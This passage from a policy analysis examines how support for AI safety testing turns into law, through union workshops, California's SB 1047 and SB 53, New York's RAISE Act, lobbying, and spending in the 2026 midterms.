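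Organisers should also check whether their own teaching divides people by party, by asking about party on an anonymous form and reporting the results for each party separately. Detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between the effects on Democrats and on Republicans takes about 1,570 people who attend and as many who are still waiting to attend, even if the parties are equally represented. That is four times the number needed to detect an average effect of the same size. One class is too small, so several unions would have to use the same questions and combine their answers.

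## How public support becomes law

Equal shares of Democrats and Republicans want AI companies to test their models before release, but Congress had not required it by the November 2026 elections. Popular bills often fail because few voters choose a candidate based on them, the companies that would bear the costs fight them hard, and lawmakers hear from very few of the people who support them.

### Why a majority is often not enough

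A testing law would cost a few companies a lot of money and make each citizen slightly safer. The companies therefore have good reason to hire lobbyists, while a citizen who mildly supports the law has little reason to contact a legislator. Transformer's *The AI midterms have already begun* reports that in the third quarter of 2025, Meta spent $5.8 million on lobbying, Nvidia $1.9 million, Anthropic $1.01 million and OpenAI $920,000. These sums cover lobbying on all issues, and the companies did not all want the same thing. Anthropic, for instance, supported California's SB 53.

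Organised opponents sometimes lose. Of the bills that California's Chamber of Commerce opposed in 2024, the governor vetoed 21 and signed 30, according to the chamber's newsletter, CalChamber (2024). The chamber listed the veto of an AI safety bill, SB 1047, among its major wins.

Legislative procedure also favours organisations over individuals. When a California Assembly committee considered SB 53 on 11 September 2025, the chair allowed two witnesses on each side to speak for two minutes each, while everyone else could give only their name, organisation and position (transcript in CalMatters, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2025). A resident who had learned about AI at a library could have attended and stated a position, but would have had no time to explain it.

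*From Catastrophic to Concrete* cites political scientists who found that policymakers respond to public demand, at least in constituencies critical to them. It also cites Barabas (2016), who found that elites and institutions mostly determine policy on issues of low salience. These findings suggest that someone who already supports AI testing can still help a bill to require it by coming to care more about the issue.

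The paper also cites movements on civil rights, climate and gun rights that drew more public attention to their issues, and a 2012 study by Grossmann that found nearly 300 American interest groups credited with a policy change since 1945. These examples are encouraging for organisers, but a count of successes does not show how many groups tried and failed, and a group can be credited with a change it did not cause.

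### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A group holds 200 workshops for 25 people each and so reaches 5,000. Of these, 60% become more concerned about AI, half of those are still more concerned when a bill comes to a vote, and a tenth of the remainder contact a lawmaker:

5,000 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 150 people

If the 5,000 participants were spread evenly over the 435 congressional districts, their 150 calls would come to about one for every three members of the House of Representatives, which is negligible. In a single state senate district, 150 calls in the same week might matter, especially if the senator is undecided, but all 5,000 participants would have to live in that district. A California senate district has nearly a million residents, so the group would need to teach about one in 200 of them. In New Hampshire, where a state senator represents fewer than 60,000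 people, it would need to teach about one in twelve.

The table shows how the result changes when one figure changes and the others stay the same.

| Change to the example | People who contact a lawmaker |
|---|---|
| No change | 150 |
| 400 workshops instead of 200 | 300 |
| Everyone becomes more concerned, not 60% | 250 |
| Everyone who becomes more concerned stays so, not half | 300 |
| Everyone still more concerned makes contact, not a tenth | 1,500 |
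| Only 3% of those still more concerned make contact | 45 |

Even a perfectly persuasive lesson would add only 100 people. The last step, calling a legislator, has by far the most room for improvement, and the assumed rate of one in ten may be too high. In Battiston and colleagues' experiment, only about 3% of people signed a petition through a link on their screen, which takes less effort than calling.

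Organisers could avoid some of these losses by having people write to their legislators before they leave the room, while they are still interested. If 30% of the 5,000 participants did so, lawmakers would receive 1,500 letters. Participants who were already worried could write too, whereas the example counts only those who became more worried. But this works only if a bill is pending at the time, and a legislator's staff might give less weight to a stack of similar letters.

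At eight volunteer hours per session, the workshops would also take 1,600 hours, or nearly 11 hours for each person who contacted a lawmaker. Some of those people would probably have contacted one without attending a workshop.

A union with 50,000 members can endorse the same bill with one vote of its executive board. Workshops would have to reach about 1.7 million people to produce 50,000 contacts at the rate in the example. An endorsement is less persuasive than 50,000 phone calls, because most members may never have heard of the bill, and the senator may know that. But the union can provide campaign volunteers and money, and can return next year to ask how the senator voted. Its endorsement would be more convincing if a few hundred members called too, and they are more likely to call if someone has explained the bill to them.

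### SB 1047

California's legislature passed two AI safety bills in two years. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first and signed the second, and unions supported both.

SB 1047 would have required developers of the most powerful models to adopt safety protocols before training, include a way to shut the models down, and submit to outside audits, according to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025). It would also have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. The legislature's records list the bill's sponsors as the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice, a youth-led group. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection recorded opposition from the Chamber of Commerce and the technology trade groups TechNet and the Chamber of Progress.

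The Service Employees International Union (SEIU) and the screen actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, also backed the bill. Actors already had their own AI dispute, over digital copies of performers, and Newsom had signed two bills on that subject. A group of celebrities, many of them SAG-AFTRA members, wrote to urge him to sign SB 1047 as well. They thanked him for the earlier laws but argued that the safety bill would protect everyone, not just artists. Their letter is a rare example of union members campaigning for AI safety policy that did little for their own jobs. Most of the AI industry, the former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi and eight of California's Democratic members of Congress opposed the bill.

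The Assembly passed the bill on 28 August 2024, according to FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Governor Newsom vetoed it a month later. According to a later analysis by the California Legislature, he agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe but objected to rules "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems". He may also have had political reasons, given who opposed the bill. Either way, more calls to state legislators would not have saved the bill, because they had already voted for it.

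### SB 53

After the veto, Newsom set up a working group of experts, which published its report in June 2025. The bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, and its sponsors then used the report to expand SB 53, which was already before the legislature.

The earlier version of SB 53, which dealt with whistleblowers and a public computing cluster, passed the Senate 37 to 0 in May. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53* notes that the committee had received no timely opposition. Senator Scott Wiener then added the requirements to publish safety frameworks and report incidents. The final votes were 59 to 7 in the Assembly and 29 to 8 in the Senate, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53*. The comparison suggests that advocates may learn little about support for stricter rules from a unanimous vote.

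The Senate's record lists 48 supporters and eight opponents. Three supporters represent labour: the California Federation of Labor Unions, SEIU California and a district council of the Iron Workers. The ironworkers' support fits the argument that construction unions can accept safety rules that don't stop construction. Community and advocacy supporters include Oakland Privacy, the Youth Leadership Institute and the state branch of Indivisible, a progressive network. Many of the other supporters are AI safety organisations. All eight opponents are business or trade associations.

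Forty-eight supporters did not prevent eight opponents from weakening the bill. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists changes that Wiener made "to address opposition concerns":

- The final text dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030.
- The maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million.
- The strictest rules applied to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, instead of $100 million.
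- Contractors lost the whistleblower protections that employees kept.

Audits are one of the few requests that unions and AI safety advocates share, so their removal was a loss for both. The bill still gave labour organisations three of the 14 seats on the body planning the public computing cluster, and required that body to consider how the cluster could employ existing public sector workers. That might help to explain why SEIU, which represents many public employees, supported the bill. An endorsement does not show that a union's members had learned about catastrophic risk, or even that its leaders were mainly worried about it.

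Union support also can't explain why SB 53 succeeded where SB 1047 failed, because both bills had it. The clearer differences are that SB 53 required much less and followed an expert report that the governor had commissioned. Anthropic also supported it, telling the committee it preferred disclosure to the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the previous year. Encode, a co-sponsor, said Newsom's office helped shape the final amendments, according to CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk*. Newsom signed the bill exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047.

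By then, the public had received some education about AI risk, including a few months of workshops and years of news reports about scientists' warnings. General awareness may have made the subject respectable enough for a governor to commission a report. But the sponsors' written case to legislators relied point by point on the experts' recommendations, and there is no sign that teaching workers or residents changed any legislator's vote.

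### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in 2025. As passed, it was stricter than California's SB 53. It gave developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days under SB 53, and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

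Governor Kathy Hochul then tried to weaken the bill. Transformer reported in December 2025 that she was trying to turn it "into an SB 53", California's compromise law. She signed the bill later that month, after legislators agreed to amend it. SB 53 thus became an argument for a weaker law elsewhere, although it may also have made signing any law easier for a second governor.

Unions' role in the RAISE Act is less well documented than their role in SB 53, so the case offers little evidence about whether their support helped. As with the California bills, the governor was a bigger obstacle than the legislature. Where that is so, organisers should probably not concentrate their workshops in one senator's district, because a governor answers to the whole state and might pay more attention to a statewide union, a major donor or a trusted group of experts.

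### The November 2026 midterms

Elections can turn opinion into law by changing who writes the laws. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), a law firm's advice to companies, put the result at 256 House seats to 169 and 55 Senate seats to 44, with a few seats still undecided. It described AI as a "newly prominent issue" that candidates of both parties had campaigned on. The firm expected AI to top the new Congress's agenda and told clients to prepare for hearings and subpoenas, including questions about how they test models before release.

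AI nevertheless seems to have decided few races. The morning after the election, Hashim (2026) judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that AI had not decided people's votes except in certain local races and ballot measures. Miyazaki and Thompson (2026) called this an uncontroversial early verdict in *Inside AI’s election news diet*, though they thought the fight over data centres had been heated enough to change policy in many battlegrounds. Chow (2026), however, reported in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that opposition to data centres had helped shape key races.

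Polls seem to disagree about how much AI matters to voters. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) cites an October poll by *The New York Times* and Siena that asked voters which issue mattered most to their vote. Fewer than 0.5% said AI or data centres, compared with 22% who said the economy. Yet *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that 56% of voters in an NBC exit poll called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor. The wording of the questions probably explains most of the gap. Someone angry about electricity bills might answer "the economy" to the first question and still agree, when asked, that data centres were a major factor.

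A small group of committed voters can still decide a very close election. In a House race with 300,000 votes, 0.5% is 1,500 people, which could be enough if the issue of AI changes how they vote. Brad Carson, who leads the AI safety campaign network Public First, described politics as "stitching together intense voters". Workshops might produce some of these voters, but they would need to live in competitive districts to affect the result.

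Campaigns evidently thought the subject was worth spending money on. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 federal and gubernatorial races with advertisements about holding technology companies accountable, compared with two such advertisements by Democrats and their allies from 2020 to 2024. The group campaigns against large technology companies and wants Democrats to keep using the message, so its count deserves some caution. Most of the advertisements linked the industry to living costs or corruption, but one in Montana showed the safety researcher Paul Christiano warning that AI might cause human extinction.

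Politicians are already using the result to argue for legislation. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, wrote in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (2026) that voters had backed AI guardrails and that her party could not wait until 2028 to deliver them. In *Republicans lost the AI argument in 2026*, Spicer (2026) urged Republicans to win the issue back by putting President Trump's AI accord into law. Neither article proves what voters wanted, but if enough lawmakers believe that voters demanded AI rules, they may act on that belief.

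Hashim expects Congress to pass a bill in early 2027 that requires testing and government approval for the most powerful models. With 55 seats, Democrats would still need five Republican senators to reach the 60 votes most bills require. If Trump vetoed the bill, overriding him would take at least 12 Republican senators and 34 Republican representatives, even if every Democrat voted to override. Hashim thinks the defeat could make Trump more willing to sign, but admits that nothing about Trump is certain.

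Mills Rodrigo argues that the labour movement cannot build on the votes against data centres unless it settles its internal disagreement or overrules some of its most powerful members. A testing bill would not necessarily divide unions in the same way.

### Briefing lawmakers and spending on elections

Advocates with limited money could skip the public and talk to lawmakers directly. This is relatively cheap, since a few specialists can brief a whole committee, and it can work quickly. In mid-2025, the US Senate considered blocking state AI laws for ten years. Encode says it led five open letters against the plan in little more than a month. According to Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?*, the plan collapsed within a day when one Republican senator, Marsha Blackburn, abandoned a deal on it. Encode's letters may not have persuaded Blackburn, but the episode shows that the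 fate of a policy can depend on one lawmaker.

A lawmaker can listen to a briefing and do nothing. The lawmaker may also leave office, and advocates then have to start again with a successor. California's working group did get a law within months, but the law was mild.

Election campaigns cost far more. Gage reports that political funds focused on AI had spent $72.3 million on the campaign by 6 November 2026. Groups that oppose strict regulation spent $27.9 million, and groups that favour it spent $44.4 million. Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First's nonprofit arm, so even the safety side depended heavily on an AI company. Two unions, the AFT and the American Association of University Professors, also contributed to the Guardrails Alliance, which opposes candidates close to the industry.

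The safety side's impressive election results may reflect party much more than AI money. The industry-funded network Leading the Future lost all three competitive general election races it entered, and all 11 candidates whom the Guardrails Alliance and a similar group targeted lost. But most of the 11 were Republicans in a year when Democrats won almost everywhere. Public First is a better test because it backed candidates of both parties, and its Democrats won while its Republicans mostly lost. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, likewise found that most Republicans whom AI funds supported lost.

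Spending can influence lawmakers without changing many votes, because lawmakers may fear becoming the next target. Hashim thinks members of Congress will now fear the industry's funds less. The winners Public First supported included Scott Wiener, who can now propose in Congress the kind of law that California passed. But Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the money going to opposing camps had polarised the field and weakened policy responses.

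| Method | Cost | Speed | How long the effect may last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workshops | Nearly 11 volunteer hours per contact with a lawmaker, in the invented example | Months or years | Uncertain, and probably short without further contact |
| Briefing lawmakers | Staff time and travel | Weeks or months | Until the official leaves or loses interest |
| Election spending | $44.4 million by pro-regulation groups in 2026 | Up to two years, until the next election | Two years for a House seat, six for a Senate seat |

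Money can also buy the appearance of public support. Transformer reported that Build American AI, an industry group, spent at least half a million dollars on advertisements to gather a list of more than 500,000 supporters. That is roughly a dollar a name, far less than the volunteer time for a workshop is worth. But joining such a list may take only one tap on a phone, and a lawmaker who asked to meet ten supporters in the district might not find ten willing to come. Workshops and union courses can supply people who would attend that meeting, so they are more useful for supporting a lobbying campaign than for replacing one.

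### Is education too slow?

If Congress passes a testing law in early 2027, a national education programme that starts now will have almost no influence on it. The 200 workshops in the invented example are about four times the number that the AI Safety Awareness Project had counted in libraries by January 2026. Someone who expects dangerous AI systems within two or three years could reasonably conclude that any time spent on library workshops would be better spent meeting with legislators.

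Supporters of education reply that political change is uneven. An incident can suddenly make lawmakers and voters pay attention, and organisations that are already prepared can act before that attention fades. There is some evidence for the first part, that incidents draw attention. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* reports that Google searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero, despite years of warnings about extinction, until late August 2025, when newspapers covered suicides linked to chatbots.

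SB 53 supports the second part, although its opening came from an expert working group's report rather than an accident. Encode and Economic Security California Action had sponsored SB 1047, so they already had experience, allies and a legislator willing to author the bill. This let them announce a much broader version of SB 53 a month after the report. A group that had only just begun to discuss AI would probably have missed the chance.

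But a few professionals did most of the preparation that mattered in California, and it did not require thousands of residents to have taken a class. When an incident creates an opening for legislation, it also favours whichever bill fits the incident, which may set age limits for chatbots rather than require safety tests. AI companies can prepare too, and may have a weaker bill ready.

A union that accepts the reply should therefore begin with the people who could act first. It could agree its position on testing and incident reports now, teach a few stewards in each region what those rules would do, and keep a list of members by legislative district. After a serious incident, the stewards could explain the bill to colleagues the next morning, and the union could ask members to call within the week. The same people could help defend a law later, since Congress may try again to override state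 AI rules and opponents of the 2025 attempt had only weeks to organise.
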